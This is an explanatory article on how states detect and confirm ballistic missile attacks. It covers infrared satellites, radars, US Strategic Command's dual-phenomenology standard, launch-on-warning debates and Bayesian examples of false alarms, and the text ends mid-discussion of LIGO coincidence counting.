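# Dual phenomenology and the confirmation of missile attacks in states with thin early-warning networks

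## How missile attacks are detected and what is decided on the warning

Early warning is the detection and reporting of a missile attack while the missiles are still in flight. Governments first built early-warning systems in the 1950s to spot formations of bombers, and later extended them to missiles. The Star's *Explainer-How the US tracks ballistic missile launches* (2024) recounts that the earliest missile-warning systems used enormous ground radars to search for missiles rising over the horizon. In the early 1970s the United States added satellites that detect the heat of a rocket engine. It checks radar and satellite reports against each other before it accepts that an attack is real. Engineers call this practice dual phenomenology because the two types of sensor measure different physical effects. India, Pakistan, North Korea and Iran have much thinner networks, and their leaders may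 have to judge an attack from one type of sensor alone. How much this handicaps them depends on what each sensor can detect and when, and on what the government intends to do once warned.

### The three phases of flight

A ballistic missile burns its fuel in the first few minutes and coasts the rest of the way. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) put the flight time of a Soviet intercontinental missile to North America at about 30 minutes. A missile on the longer, 11,000 km route from North Korea to Boston would take about 40 minutes, according to the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025).

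During powered flight, or the boost phase, the missile climbs and trails a bright plume of hot gas. The American Physical Society estimates that this phase lasts three to five minutes for current intercontinental missiles, while Lamb (2026), in *The Golden Dome Proposal*, estimates two to five. Much of the difference comes from the fuel. Kleppner, Lamb and Mosher (2004), in *Boost-Phase Defense Against Intercontinental Ballistic Missiles*, modelled a liquid-fuelled missile that burned for 240 seconds and two solid-fuelled ones that burned for 170. The missile is easiest to detect by heat during this phase, but it is still so low that the curve of the Earth hides it from a radar on another continent.

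Free flight, or the midcourse phase, begins when the last engine stops. The warhead, the spent final stage and any debris or decoys travel together through space for 20 to 30 minutes. They have no plume, so sensors that rely on one can't detect them, but they do reflect radio waves. Their motion is very regular because, without air to slow them, only gravity shapes their path.

Re-entry, or the terminal phase, starts at about 100 km altitude, where the air begins to slow the warhead, and lasts less than a minute. A radar near the target can still track the warhead, but the information comes too late to affect any decision.

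### Infrared warning satellites

An infrared warning satellite detects the heat of a rocket engine during powered flight. The best-documented example is the American Defense Support Program, which began in 1970. According to the US Air Force textbook chapter *Missile Warning Systems* (AU Space Primer, 2003), the program's satellites keep pace with the Earth's rotation at an altitude of about 22,000 miles, and three of them can cover almost the whole globe.

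*False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes an early-warning satellite that carries a telescope with a row of roughly 6,000 heat-sensitive detectors. The satellite spins once every ten seconds, so the row sweeps across the whole visible face of the Earth. Each detector records the infrared light from one square after another, each about a kilometre across. The main source of confusion is sunlight reflected from clouds. To suppress it, the designers chose wavelengths (2.7 and 4.3 micrometres) that water vapour and carbon dioxide absorb. Rocket exhaust consists mainly of these two gases and glows strongly at the same wavelengths, while sunlight reflected from a low cloud crosses the absorbing air twice and largely disappears. But the same air also hides the exhaust until the missile has climbed to 10 or 15 km, which delays the warning by about a minute.

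Newer sensors could save only some of that minute. Kleppner and colleagues considered a satellite with the best detectors then in the laboratory, able to see down to the ground once a second. It would still miss a rocket until the rocket rose above any dense cloud, which seldom reaches higher than 7 km at middle latitudes. The American Physical Society's timings imply a first detection about 45 seconds after launch for a liquid-fuelled missile and about 30 seconds for a faster solid-fuelled one.

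A bright spot may be a missile, a jet aircraft or a large fire. On the Defense Support Program satellites, a processor subtracts the slowly varying background and then discards every signal below a set threshold. The remaining signals go to the ground, where a comparison with the sweeps ten seconds earlier and later removes most of the false ones. In ten seconds a missile has usually moved into another square, while a reflection from a cloud has hardly moved.

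A rough calculation shows why one sweep would not be enough. The satellite sees a little less than half of the Earth's surface, so each sweep tests more than 200 million squares. If one square in a billion crossed the threshold by chance, the satellite would still produce a false signal about every 50 seconds, or some 1,700 a day. Repeated sweeps reduce the number of false signals, but if a solid-fuelled missile burns for 170 seconds and comes into view after a minute, the satellite has time for only about eleven before the engine stops. By then it has recorded where the missile started and roughly where it was heading, but it cannot follow the warhead after that.

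The later Space-Based Infrared System, whose first dedicated satellite went into orbit in 2011, also detects missile launches by their heat. It can scan a wide territory and stare at one area of concern at the same time, according to *Sensors and Command and Control*, a survey by the Washington think tank CSIS.

### Early-warning radars

A radar sends out radio waves and detects the echoes from objects. The delay of an echo gives the distance to the object, and the direction of the beam gives its bearing. Since the object need not be hot, a radar can track a warhead in free flight, after an infrared warning satellite has lost it.

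The main limitation of ground-based radar is the horizon. Its radio waves travel in nearly straight lines while the Earth curves away, so an object 1,000 km from the radar must be about 80 km high before it clears the horizon. At 2,000 km it must be about 330 km high, and at 3,000 km nearly 780 km. For this reason, as CSIS points out, a country that relies on ground radars has to place them close to the likely launch areas or accept a later warning.

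PAVE PAWS is a type of early-warning radar that the United States built to detect missiles launched from submarines. Each radar has two flat faces tilted back from the vertical, with about 1,800 antenna elements on each face. Computers steer the beam electronically and can shift it in milliseconds, while a dish might take up to a minute to turn. The AU Space Primer gives a range of about 3,000 nautical miles (5,500 km) across an arc of 240 degrees. At that distance the radar can detect an object the size of a small car. Its fairly low radio frequency is suited to searching large volumes of space but gives a coarse picture, with little ability to tell a warhead from the debris around it.

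The radar's computers calculate an object's position and velocity from several echoes. Because gravity is the only force acting on the object, they can then work out the rest of its path and where it will hit the ground. An early-warning radar can therefore estimate how many missiles are coming and where they will probably land. But harmless objects can trigger false warnings. Hart and Goldwater record that in October 1979 an American radar generated a false report of a launch and an impact after picking up an old rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit.

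In a 30-minute flight, the satellite normally reports first, about a minute after launch, and its report directs the radars' search. The missile's plume goes out a few minutes later, but the radars cannot detect the missile until it clears the horizon. The first American missile-warning radars, which came into service in the early 1960s, gave about 15 minutes' warning, according to the National Security Archive (2019), a research group that publishes declassified documents. Forden and colleagues give the same figure for the Soviet radars and say that satellites were meant to extend it to perhaps 30 minutes. With these warning times, the satellite report would be the only one for more than ten minutes. A radar close to the launch site can shorten this gap considerably, while between neighbouring countries the whole flight may be shorter than the gap.

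### False alarms and missed attacks

A false alarm is a report of an attack when there is none, and a missed attack is a failure to report missiles in flight. If engineers raise the satellite's detection threshold, fewer sunlit clouds cause false alarms, but the system also misses more faint missile plumes. Lowering the threshold has the opposite effect. The only way to reduce both errors together is to get more information from a better detector, a second sensor or a longer look, though a longer look uses up warning time.

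Hart and Goldwater called this balance a continuing problem, and their figures show that the American system leaned towards raising false alarms rather than missing launches. Whenever a detection needed evaluation, duty officers at the main command posts held a missile display conference. In 1979 and the first half of 1980 they held 3,703 routine ones, for causes such as natural heat sources and changes to the sensors. They held another 147, about one every four days, because a detection might have meant a threat to North America. Officers moved up to the next level, a threat assessment conference, only four times, and they had never convened the highest level, which brings in the president. They held one of the four threat assessment conferences because a real missile, one of four launched in a Soviet training exercise, appeared to be on an unusual course. A system that hardly ever misses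 a launch produces a steady flow of doubtful reports, and it is workable only if somebody can dismiss them quickly.

The American Physical Society says machine learning might speed up the estimate of a missile's path, though by how much is unknown. A machine-learning classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new data into categories, such as "missile" and "not a missile". Its confidence score, usually between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the new data fit a category. This score is not automatically the probability that an attack is under way. Someone still has to choose the score that triggers the alarm, so the trade-off between false alarms and missed attacks remains.

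### Launch on warning and riding out

The harm a false alarm can do depends on the plan it triggers. Launch on warning means retaliating after sensors detect an attack but before it lands. Riding out means waiting until the attack has landed before deciding how to respond. American documents also use the term launch under attack, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff defined the same way as launch on warning. According to the National Security Archive, the former missile officer Bruce Blair distinguished the two, saying that under launch under attack, commanders would have to wait for confirmation.

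The case for firing early is that an attacker knows where fixed silos are, so a government that waits may lose the missiles in them. Harold Brown, later US secretary of defense, argued in 1970 that the possibility of a launch on warning would make a Soviet strike on the silos risky and unattractive. War on the Rocks' *Why America Has a Launch on Attack Option* makes much the same argument about Russia today, that the option protects the land-based missiles and deters attacks on them.

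Opponents of launch on warning have usually argued from the fact that nobody can call a missile back. Analysts on the staff of the US National Security Council made this point when the first warning radars were still under construction. They thought it essential to avoid launching missiles on a false warning because missiles, unlike bombers sent up on a doubtful one, could not turn round later. Paul Nitze, a veteran official, called launch on warning "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis. Robert McNamara, secretary of defense in the 1960s, believed that 15 minutes was enough time to assess a warning and get an order out. According to a witness, he nevertheless swore that the country would never launch on warning while he held office, even if it had to build 10,000 missiles so that enough would survive.

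The objection is strong because a government that launches on warning must decide before it can find out whether the alarm is false. A government that rides out the warning will know within half an hour, when warheads either arrive or don't, and if the alarm was false it will have done nothing irreversible. If a government launches on a false alarm, its own missiles start the war, and the other side's sensors will detect a real attack. Launching on warning also makes a missed attack more harmful. Missing an attack changes rather little for a government that intends to wait and has forces that can survive the blow, but a government that counts on launching in time can lose the missiles in their silos. That government has reason to keep its sensors sensitive and accept more false alarms, even though false alarms are most dangerous under its policy.

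A state that receives a warning has very little time to assess it, because the launch order must still reach the crews and the missiles must get clear. A 1975 RAND report found that American Minuteman missiles would be at high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* cites estimates that the president would have less than ten minutes to take in the information and choose. In *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, the nonproliferation researcher Jeffrey Lewis works through the half-hour timeline step by step and estimates that the president would have two or three minutes at best.

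Governments have tended to be vague about whether they would launch on warning. A directive President Reagan signed in 1981 stated that the United States would not rely on launch on warning in an irrevocable manner, but that Soviet planners should remain uncertain about it. The National Security Archive reads Vladimir Putin's remarks in 2018 as strongly suggesting that Russia is prepared to strike back on warning, and the Pentagon says that China is moving toward the same posture. The Soviet Union took some time to adopt it. The evidence on Soviet planning is thin, but it appears that in the late 1960s and early 1970s Soviet leaders did not regard launch on warning as a real possibility, because their early-warning systems were not good enough to justify a quick launch.

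## What counts as dual phenomenology

A government that may act on a warning needs a rule for when the warning counts as confirmed. The most detailed public rule comes from US Strategic Command, which commands American nuclear forces. In 2011 it issued Strategic Instruction 534-16, a 111-page manual on detecting missile launches and nuclear explosions. The Nautilus Institute, a research group, obtained a redacted copy in 2018 through a freedom-of-information request. Its director, Hayes (2026), discusses the manual in fifteen points in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*. Strategic Command may have replaced the manual since, but Hayes thinks its main design still holds.

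### The definition

The term appears in the manual's definition of warning coverage, which is the system's ability "to provide dual phenomenology detection of ICBM and SLBM launches" (intercontinental and submarine-launched ballistic missiles). *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3* (nuclear command, control and communications), a chapter of a Department of Defense handbook, says more generally that staff assessing a possible attack use two independent sources that rely on different physical principles and relate to the same event. A report of an attack therefore meets the standard only if the two sensors measure different physical effects, a false alarm in one does not make a false alarm in the other more likely, and both have detected the same missile.

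Crews compare the satellite and radar reports to check that both sensors have detected the same missile. An infrared warning satellite records where and when a missile rose and roughly where it was heading, so crews can predict when and in which direction it should clear a particular radar's horizon. Once the radar picks up an object, its computers can trace the path back to a launch point and forward to an impact point. If the radar's launch point agrees with the satellite's, the two reports very probably concern one missile. The check is imperfect because the satellite's report also directs the radar's search. A false satellite report cannot create a radar echo, but it may incline an operator to mistake a doubtful echo for a missile.

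Even a perfect match between the two sensors establishes only that a missile is in flight and roughly where it will land. Neither sensor can detect what kind of warhead the missile carries or whether somebody fired it by mistake.

### Detection, discrimination and notification

Strategic Command divides warning into detection, discrimination and notification. In detection, a sensor or its operator distinguishes an event from known satellites and from background noise such as the aurora, solar glare or interference. Anything that looks enough like a missile can trigger a report.

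Discrimination means working out whether the event is a threat. Analysts look at features such as its location and direction. A missile counts as a threat if it could endanger North America, the waters within 100 nautical miles (185 km) of its coast, Hawaii, or American forces, allies or national security interests. Most launches do not meet this definition. Hayes says the crews who operate the warning satellites at Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado typically see six to 20 missiles in a quiet shift, while in some recent wars the two sides have fired hundreds in a day. American and Canadian launches that crews know about in advance form a separate category.

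At the notification stage, the crew sends the result to the command centres by computer link or voice, with the details decision-makers need about who launched what, when and where.

Each of these tasks has its own rate of anomalous reports, meaning reports of something other than what was there. Strategic Command treats the rate as adjustable but concedes that the potential for such reports "can never be eliminated". A second type of sensor can help with two of the tasks. The radar should find nothing if the satellite has mistaken a reflection for a rocket, and it can show more precisely where a real rocket will land.

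Hayes finds it awkward that the manual repeatedly states that warning must be "unambiguous" but also states that errors will always occur. He thinks that designing procedures around unambiguous information is often misleading, because real information normally arrives degraded. This is a fair criticism of the wording, but dual phenomenology makes sense only if each sensor's report is assumed to be ambiguous, since crews would otherwise not need a second report.

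### How Strategic Command rates its coverage

Strategic Command rates infrared and radar coverage separately, by the share of a defined threat area that each type of sensor can currently cover. The rating is red below 25 percent, yellow from 25 to 74.9 percent, and green at 75 percent or above.

Two green ratings do not guarantee that both types of sensor cover the same three quarters of the area. If infrared and radar each cover exactly 75 percent, dual coverage is 75 percent when their gaps coincide but only 50 percent when the gaps do not overlap. In general, when one type covers a share *a* of the area and the other a share *b*, the overlap is at least *a* + *b* − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller share. Two types that each cover 50 percent, well within the yellow range, may not overlap at all.

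The upper limit is the important one for thin early-warning networks. A state with no infrared warning satellites has an infrared share of zero, so its dual coverage is also zero, however many radars it builds. More radars can fill gaps and provide spares, but the state still has only one type of sensor.

### The faster rule for short-range missiles

Strategic Command applies a different standard to theatre ballistic missiles, which have a shorter range and threaten troops and allies within one region. These missiles arrive so soon that regional commanders have adopted what they call "assured" warning. Crews send the fastest report they can instead of waiting for an unambiguous one, and commanders accept more false reports as a result.

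The crew that first detects a launch immediately opens a voice conference. It announces whether there was one launch or several, the country of origin and, if the regional commander requires it, the areas at risk. The Missile Warning Center, a central analysis post, works out whether the event is real only after this announcement, and then passes on a summary. If the event is not real, the crew that reported it sends a cancellation.

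The rule is sensible when a false alarm does little harm. The Space Review's *The origins and evolution of the Defense Support Program (part 1)* gives an example from January 2020, when American forces expected an Iranian missile attack. Infrared warning satellites watched the launch sites, detected the missiles and predicted their targets early enough for troops in Iraq to take cover. If the alarm had been false, the troops would have spent a few minutes in shelters needlessly.

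A strategic warning network is supposed to lose speed before certainty when it is damaged, unlike a theatre network, which sacrifices certainty for speed by design. Strategic Command requires the part of the strategic system meant to work under attack to keep supplying unambiguous and accurate information until it is physically destroyed, but allows that information to arrive late.

The two standards are hard to keep apart, however, because theatre and strategic warning use the same satellites and main ground station. Hayes points out that a fault in these could affect both kinds of warning at once. A crew also has to decide very quickly which kind of missile it is looking at, and the manual lists reporting a theatre missile as a strategic one, or the reverse, among the errors to expect.

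Two nuclear-armed neighbours cannot divide the problem in this way, because a short-range missile fired by one may carry a nuclear warhead to the other's capital. The short flight time is a reason to use the theatre rule, but a false alarm could have consequences that warrant the strategic one.

### Practices that resemble dual phenomenology

Several other safeguards can easily be confused with dual phenomenology because they also involve two of something. The closest is stereo viewing, in which two infrared satellites watch the same missile from different angles. Comparing the two lines of sight gives the missile's position in three dimensions, which a single satellite can only estimate. For theatre warning, Strategic Command gives its satellites a green rating in a region only if they have stereo coverage of all of it. Stereo viewing also protects against a fault in one satellite's detectors,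 and a reflection that dazzles one satellite may be invisible from the other's position. But both satellites measure heat, and a large fire or an exploding ammunition dump is hot from every angle, so a second infrared view cannot rule it out as a missile the way a radar can by finding nothing in the sky.

A second radar of the same type can take over if the first breaks down, and it can show that an echo did not come from a faulty receiver. But an old rocket body falling out of orbit through both beams will return a genuine echo to both radars. Their agreement shows that an object is there, but not whether it is a missile.

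The two-person rule requires two authorised people to take part in a sensitive act. This guards against a disloyal, disturbed or careless individual, but it does not check the sensors. If both people are looking at the same false display, their agreement adds no evidence of an attack.

Hayes distinguishes the two-person rule from two-action release, another procedure in the manual. Two-action release requires one operator at a theatre warning site to take two separate actions, such as pressing the release button twice, before a missile report goes out. This is meant to prevent accidental reports. An operator who believes a false alarm will still press the button twice, and in a crisis or war the site commander may drop the second action to save time.

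Sensor fusion is harder to tell apart from dual phenomenology because it may use the same infrared and radar data. A fusion program combines data from several sensors into one estimate or verdict, whereas dual phenomenology requires each type of sensor to detect the missile by itself. Suppose a fusion program gives the heat signal and the radar signal a score between 0 and 1 each, adds the scores, and raises the alarm at 0.9. A heat score of 0.95 will raise the alarm even if the radar has detected nothing, but it won't satisfy a dual rule that requires at least 0.5 from each sensor. The fusion program will also raise the alarm on two scores of 0.45, which the dual rule would reject. This ability to combine weak signals is the main attraction of fusion, since two faint signals together may be good evidence of a real missile.

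Fusion can also take place within a single phenomenology. The main ground station in Colorado already combines data from different infrared warning satellites into event reports, but all of that data comes from detecting heat. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, expect strategic warning systems to use AI-driven fusion to reduce false positives and confirm threats faster. Fusion may do both, but if commanders receive only the combined result, they can't tell whether the radar detected a missile or found nothing and was outweighed by the satellite data. To keep the cross-check, they would need to see the separate reports alongside the fused one.

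### How the second type of sensor came about

Confirming attacks was not the main reason the United States added infrared warning satellites to its radars. The radars came first and were initially meant to detect bombers. According to Larsen's history of American nuclear command, the United States and Canada began work on the Distant Early Warning radars in 1955. The first missile-warning radars, the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, followed in the early 1960s at Clear in Alaska, Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England.

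Research on heat detection had begun even earlier. Richelson (2013), in *Space-Based Early Warning*, dates the first American studies to 1948. In 1955 William Kellogg and Sidney Passman of the RAND Corporation, which advised the Air Force, suggested that satellites might detect missiles by their heat. By late 1958 the Air Force had a programme called the Missile Defense Alarm System (MIDAS). One plan called for 20 satellites at an altitude of 1,000 miles (1,600 km), and a later one for 12 at twice that height.

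Many experts doubted that MIDAS would work, mainly because they feared that heat from the Earth and reflections from clouds would mask a missile's infrared signal. In 1959, a panel of presidential science advisers concluded that building the system was not yet justified. The first test satellite fell into the Atlantic in February 1960, and the second reached orbit that May but sent back infrared data only briefly. MIDAS 7 settled the question in May 1963 by detecting launches of American Minuteman and Polaris missiles.

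By then McNamara had ordered the Air Force to drop its plans to deploy MIDAS. According to the National Security Archive, he did so because it cost too much, it duplicated other warning systems, and stronger silos made early warning less important. A satellite does duplicate a radar's job of reporting an attack, but having both makes it possible to check whether a report is true.

When the Air Force returned to the idea in the mid-1960s, it again argued mainly that satellites would detect more attacks and detect them sooner. The Space Review notes that satellites could extend the radars' 15 minutes of warning to as much as 27. They could also detect a new Soviet weapon that put a warhead into a partial orbit and could send it over the South Pole, an approach the American radars did not cover. A further benefit was that satellites could serve as a "countercheck" on radar, against false alarms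 as well as surprise attack. The satellites might have been the only sensors to detect an attack over the South Pole, so there would have been no cross-check on their warning.

The number of satellites the Air Force had to buy depended on their orbit. A system in low orbit might have needed 20 or more, and one in long elliptical orbits nine or ten. Two could be enough in geosynchronous orbit, where a satellite keeps pace with the Earth's rotation. The Air Force chose geosynchronous orbit in 1965, and the system became the Defense Support Program. Even the United States, the richest country, acquired dual coverage one region at a time. The first satellite missed its intended orbit in November 1970. The second, launched in May 1971, covered the Soviet and Chinese missile fields from above the Indian Ocean, and a third covered most of the Atlantic and the eastern Pacific from 1972. No satellite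 covered the western Pacific until a fourth was launched in June 1973, so before then radar might have been the only source of warning of a missile fired by a submarine there.

By 1980 the cross-check had itself become a reason for having the system. Hart and Goldwater called dual phenomenology a long-standing "fundamental and critical design feature" that helped staff evaluate ambiguous data. Analysts at the aerospace company McDonnell Douglas had gone further, judging that there was an "infinitesimal" chance that two systems measuring "entirely different phenomena" would raise matching false alarms at the same time. That conclusion holds only if the systems are independent sensors.

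### Whether the rule binds the president

In the public documents, dual phenomenology is a standard for the people who assess warnings, not a condition that a president must meet before ordering a launch. The Department of Defense says only that two sources "help clarify" the situation and give the assessment the highest possible credibility. The assessment combines the sensor data with the judgement of the commander of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that warns of attacks on North America. The commander can therefore express some confidence that an attack is under way even if only one type of sensor has reported it.

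The president may also hear of an attack before the radars can confirm it. Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, explains that warning teams send their commanders an initial confidence assessment soon after the satellites detect a launch. If their confidence is high enough, and especially if the country is already in a crisis, somebody would probably alert the president within minutes. The radars would not detect an intercontinental missile until about ten minutes after launch, depending on where it came from. General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that officials normally bring in more senior people in stages as they try to confirm a warning. In a massive surprise attack, however, they would probably bring in the president immediately.

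Once on the line, the president has no legal duty to consult anyone or obtain anyone's approval, so no adviser can make the president wait for the radars. An article on nuclear command modernisation in War on the Rocks links launch under attack to warning data that indicate "medium or high confidence" in a threat. A report from a second sensor would normally raise confidence, but the phrase sets no minimum number of sensors.

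Officials have long disagreed about how much evidence a president should have. In the early 1970s Frank Perez, a State Department intelligence official, thought that satellites and a long-range radar system could detect a mass launch, and that a newer type of radar could then establish the size and targets of the attack with "absolute certainty". The Blue Ribbon Defense Panel, an official review, was much more doubtful in 1970, and thought that possibly no president could be sure of an attack until nuclear explosions had been confirmed. RAND analysts asked in 1975 whether a decision to launch should require confirmed reports of explosions on American soil.

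A nuclear explosion would provide another kind of physical evidence, and American satellites carry sensors to detect one. But a president who waited for that evidence would no longer be launching on warning in the full sense, since the first warheads would already have landed. A president who wants to launch before then must either act on heat alone or wait about ten minutes for the radars to report. Officers can make waiting more likely by reporting low confidence in an unconfirmed warning, but they cannot require it.

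### The American and Russian networks

The United States still uses both types of sensor. The newer Space-Based Infrared System has taken over most of the work of the Defense Support Program, and Knight-Boyle lists five main radar sites, in Greenland, the United Kingdom, Alaska, California and Massachusetts. Investment in the two types is uneven. GAO's *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026), an audit for Congress, covers a new group of low-orbit satellites for detecting and tracking missiles, and the auditors want the agency in charge to be more realistic about the risks of delay. Schiess, a Space Force general, told Congress in a statement on the 2026 budget that the upgraded early-warning radars had a backlog of obsolescence problems. More infrared satellites will improve the network's tracking and give it more spares, but they cannot replace the radars as a second phenomenology.

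The Soviet Union also built both types of sensor. According to The Space Review, it put its satellites into elliptical orbits because its northern position made geosynchronous satellites harder to operate. After the country broke up in 1991, both the radar and satellite networks deteriorated. The Nautilus Institute wrote in 2019 that several of the old Soviet radars were outside Russian territory and that most of the satellites had reached or were nearing the end of their working lives. Russia had since begun to modernise its early-warning systems as its economy recovered.

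The Russian case shows that a state can lose dual phenomenology without changing its policy. When a satellite fails, the launch areas that it alone watched lose infrared coverage, and when a new border leaves a radar in another country, the directions it faced may have no radar coverage. Russia's choice of sensors is well known, but it has not published a counterpart to Strategic Command's manual, and it is unclear whether its officers must wait for both types of sensor to report.

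### Cruise missiles and bombers

Strategic Command's definition of warning coverage applies only to ballistic missiles. Cruise missiles and bombers usually have jet engines, which produce nothing like the plume of a large rocket. American warning systems are supposed to report air attacks as well as missile attacks. The Department of Defense's broader definition, which requires two independent sources using different physical principles, could in theory apply to cruise missiles and bombers, but it is difficult to find a second sensor that can detect them.

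Infrared warning satellites can detect some aircraft. Richelson recounts that the Defense Support Program's satellites were found to detect Soviet Backfire bombers, one version of which could attack American naval vessels, and that this discovery led to a programme called Slow Walker. But a Backfire is a large supersonic aircraft with very hot engines, and detecting some flights does not mean the satellites would detect them all. A low-flying cruise missile is much harder to detect because it stays beneath the air that hides even a rocket's exhaust early in the climb.

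Radar does not have this problem, but it generally cannot detect targets below its horizon. A radar at ground level on flat terrain can detect an aircraft flying at 10 km from about 360 km away, which gives some 24 minutes of warning if the aircraft flies at 900 km/h. If the aircraft flies at 100 metres, the range falls to about 36 km and the warning to less than two and a half minutes. A radar on an aircraft or a high mountain would detect it from farther away, but would still be measuring the same physical phenomenon, radar echoes.

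The lack of a second automatic sensor matters less for bombers because they take hours to cross an ocean. US officials planning for missile attack around 1960 expected the Distant Early Warning radars to leave enough time for decisions about a bomber raid. A government can use that time to send up fighters, whose pilots can identify the aircraft by eye. Since sight depends on visible light and radar on radio echoes, the pilot's report meets the broader definition of dual phenomenology, even though it comes from a person instead of a satellite.

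None of this helps much against a cruise missile that comes into view two minutes away. Hayes doubts that the American system, which focuses on ballistic missiles, can reliably track and warn of cruise missiles and drones, even with modern equipment. If one appears on a radar at short range, operators will probably have no infrared report to compare with the echo and no time to send a pilot to look.

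## How much a second sensor adds

Bayes' rule is the standard way to work out how far a report should change the estimated chance of an attack. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't:

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a sensor's report is during an attack than when there is none. Governments keep the error rates of their warning sensors secret, so this example uses round, invented numbers. Suppose the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million, or about one attack every 2,700 years. A sensor detects 90 percent of attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 1,000, or about once every three years.

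A report from this sensor has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 ÷ 0.001 = 900. It raises the odds of an attack from one in a million to 900 in a million, so the chance is still only about 0.09 percent. The chance stays low because, over a million days, a sensor that is right on 999 quiet days out of 1,000 would still raise about 1,000 false alarms, and there would be only one attack to detect.

### Two reports and a shared fault

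If a second sensor has the same error rates and is independent of the first, their likelihood ratios multiply, so two matching reports have a combined ratio of 900 × 900 = 810,000. The odds of an attack become 0.81 to 1, a chance of about 45 percent. To get the same result from one sensor, engineers would have to cut its false alarms 900-fold, to one in about 2,500 years.

A common-cause failure removes most of this gain. Suppose that on one day in 10,000, or once every 27 years, a single fault makes both sensors report an attack. Independent false alarms coincide on only one day in a million, so the shared fault causes nearly all double false alarms. The likelihood ratio of two reports drops to about 8,000 and the chance of an attack to about 0.8 percent, although the crew sees the same two reports.

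Even if neither sensor ever raised a false alarm of its own, the likelihood ratio could not exceed 0.81 ÷ 0.0001 = 8,100, and the chance of an attack would still be about 0.8 percent. A government in this position would gain more by giving the two sensors separate communications, computers and displays than by improving the sensors themselves.

A common cause can produce a false alarm from both sensors even when neither is faulty. A research rocket is hot and reflects radio waves, so a satellite and a radar will both correctly detect it. Barrett's *False Alarms, True Dangers?* includes training exercises, along with weather and malfunctions, among the events that one country might misread as an attack.

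### The same reports in a crisis

Before any report comes in, the chance of an attack might be one in 1,000 in a crisis instead of one in a million. The table applies the same likelihood ratios to both starting probabilities.

| Reports received | Likelihood ratio | Chance of attack, quiet day | Chance of attack, crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor reports, no second sensor exists | 900 | 0.09% | 47% |
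| Both report, independent | 810,000 | 45% | 99.9% |
| Both report, shared fault possible | about 8,000 | 0.8% | 89% |
| One reports, a working second sensor is silent | about 90 | 0.009% | 8% |

In a crisis, a single report that would mean almost nothing on a quiet day makes an attack about as likely as not. But the starting chance is a guess about an adversary's intentions. If the right figure were one in 10,000, a single report would imply an 8 percent chance of attack instead of 47. Two independent reports would imply 98.8 percent instead of 99.9, so the guess would hardly matter. A state with only one type of sensor therefore depends much more on getting this political judgement right in a crisis, when it is hardest to make.

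The United States may have counted a similar guess as a second sensor. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) cites Bruce Blair's account that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to infrared satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and that positive signs from any two were enough for high confidence. Blair warned that a tense crisis and one false alarm could together meet this standard. In the example, NORAD would report high confidence in an attack that had a 47 percent chance of being real.

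### Silent and absent sensors

A working second sensor is also useful when it detects nothing. It stays silent during 10 percent of attacks and on 99.9 percent of days without one, so its silence has a likelihood ratio of about 0.1 and cuts the odds of an attack about tenfold. In the crisis example, the chance of an attack falls from 47 percent to 8 percent. An absent sensor is silent whether or not there is an attack, so its silence has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the chance stays at 47 percent.

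A second sensor's silence is evidence against an attack only if the sensor is working, covers the right area and has had time to detect the missile. Until a missile clears the horizon, a radar would detect nothing whether or not there was an attack, so its silence adds no information. If the radar has an even chance of detecting the missile, its silence roughly halves the odds of an attack. A fault that sets off both sensors is less of a problem here, because it would not produce an alarm on one and silence on the other.

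Losing a sensor is different from never having had one, because an attacker may have disabled it. According to Barrett and colleagues, NORAD was worried enough about sabotage to treat an unexplained outage during a nuclear crisis as a positive sign of attack. Bayes' rule can justify this. If an attacker would disable a radar in half of all attacks, and the radar fails for ordinary reasons on one day in 100, then an outage multiplies the odds of an attack by 50. But if the radar breaks down on one day in five, an outage multiplies them by only 2.5. A state with old or poorly maintained equipment should treat a failure as much weaker evidence of attack.

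### The cost of requiring both reports

A government that acts only when both sensors report an attack will miss more attacks than it would with one sensor. If each sensor independently misses 10 percent of attacks, both detect only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent, so missed attacks rise from 10 percent to 19. If the misses are not independent, the share both detect could be anywhere from 80 percent, if the sensors never miss the same attack, to 90 percent, if they always miss the same ones. Acting on either report would raise detection to 99 percent if the misses are independent, but it would also double the false alarms.

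Engineers can recover some of the lost detection by making each sensor more sensitive. Suppose that with a lower threshold each sensor detects 95 percent of attacks but raises a false alarm on one day in 100. Together they detect about 90 percent of attacks, as many as the original single sensor. Both raise a false alarm on the same day only one day in 10,000, compared with one in 1,000 for the single sensor. A shared fault would again reduce this benefit.

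Requiring both sensors to confirm an attack also carries less risk of missing a large one. If both sensors detect any given missile with a probability of 81 percent, and detections of different missiles are independent, they will jointly detect at least one of three missiles 99.3 percent of the time. But the detections may not be independent, since a gap in coverage could hide all three missiles.

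### Measuring coincidences without a real event

All these results depend on how often both sensors raise a false alarm together. Waiting for such events would take far too long, but physicists have found a faster way to count the ones that happen by chance. They use it to look for gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space that briefly stretch and squeeze distances. LIGO, the Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory, has detectors in Washington state and Louisiana. Each uses lasers to compare the lengths of its two 4 km arms. Many local disturbances can look like a wave in one detector, so the physicists search for signals that appear in both.

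*Observation of Gravitational Waves from a Binary Black Hole Merger* (Abbott 2016, for the LIGO and Virgo collaborations) reported the first detection of gravitational waves. On September 14, 2015, a signal appeared at a detector in Louisiana and, about 7 milliseconds later, at another in Washington State. A gravitational wave takes at most 10 milliseconds to travel between the sites, so one of the main searches accepted pairs of signals up to 15 milliseconds apart, to allow for timing errors. The physicists needed to know how often noise alone would produce such a pair, but they couldn't measure the noise by itself because nothing can shield a detector from gravitational waves.

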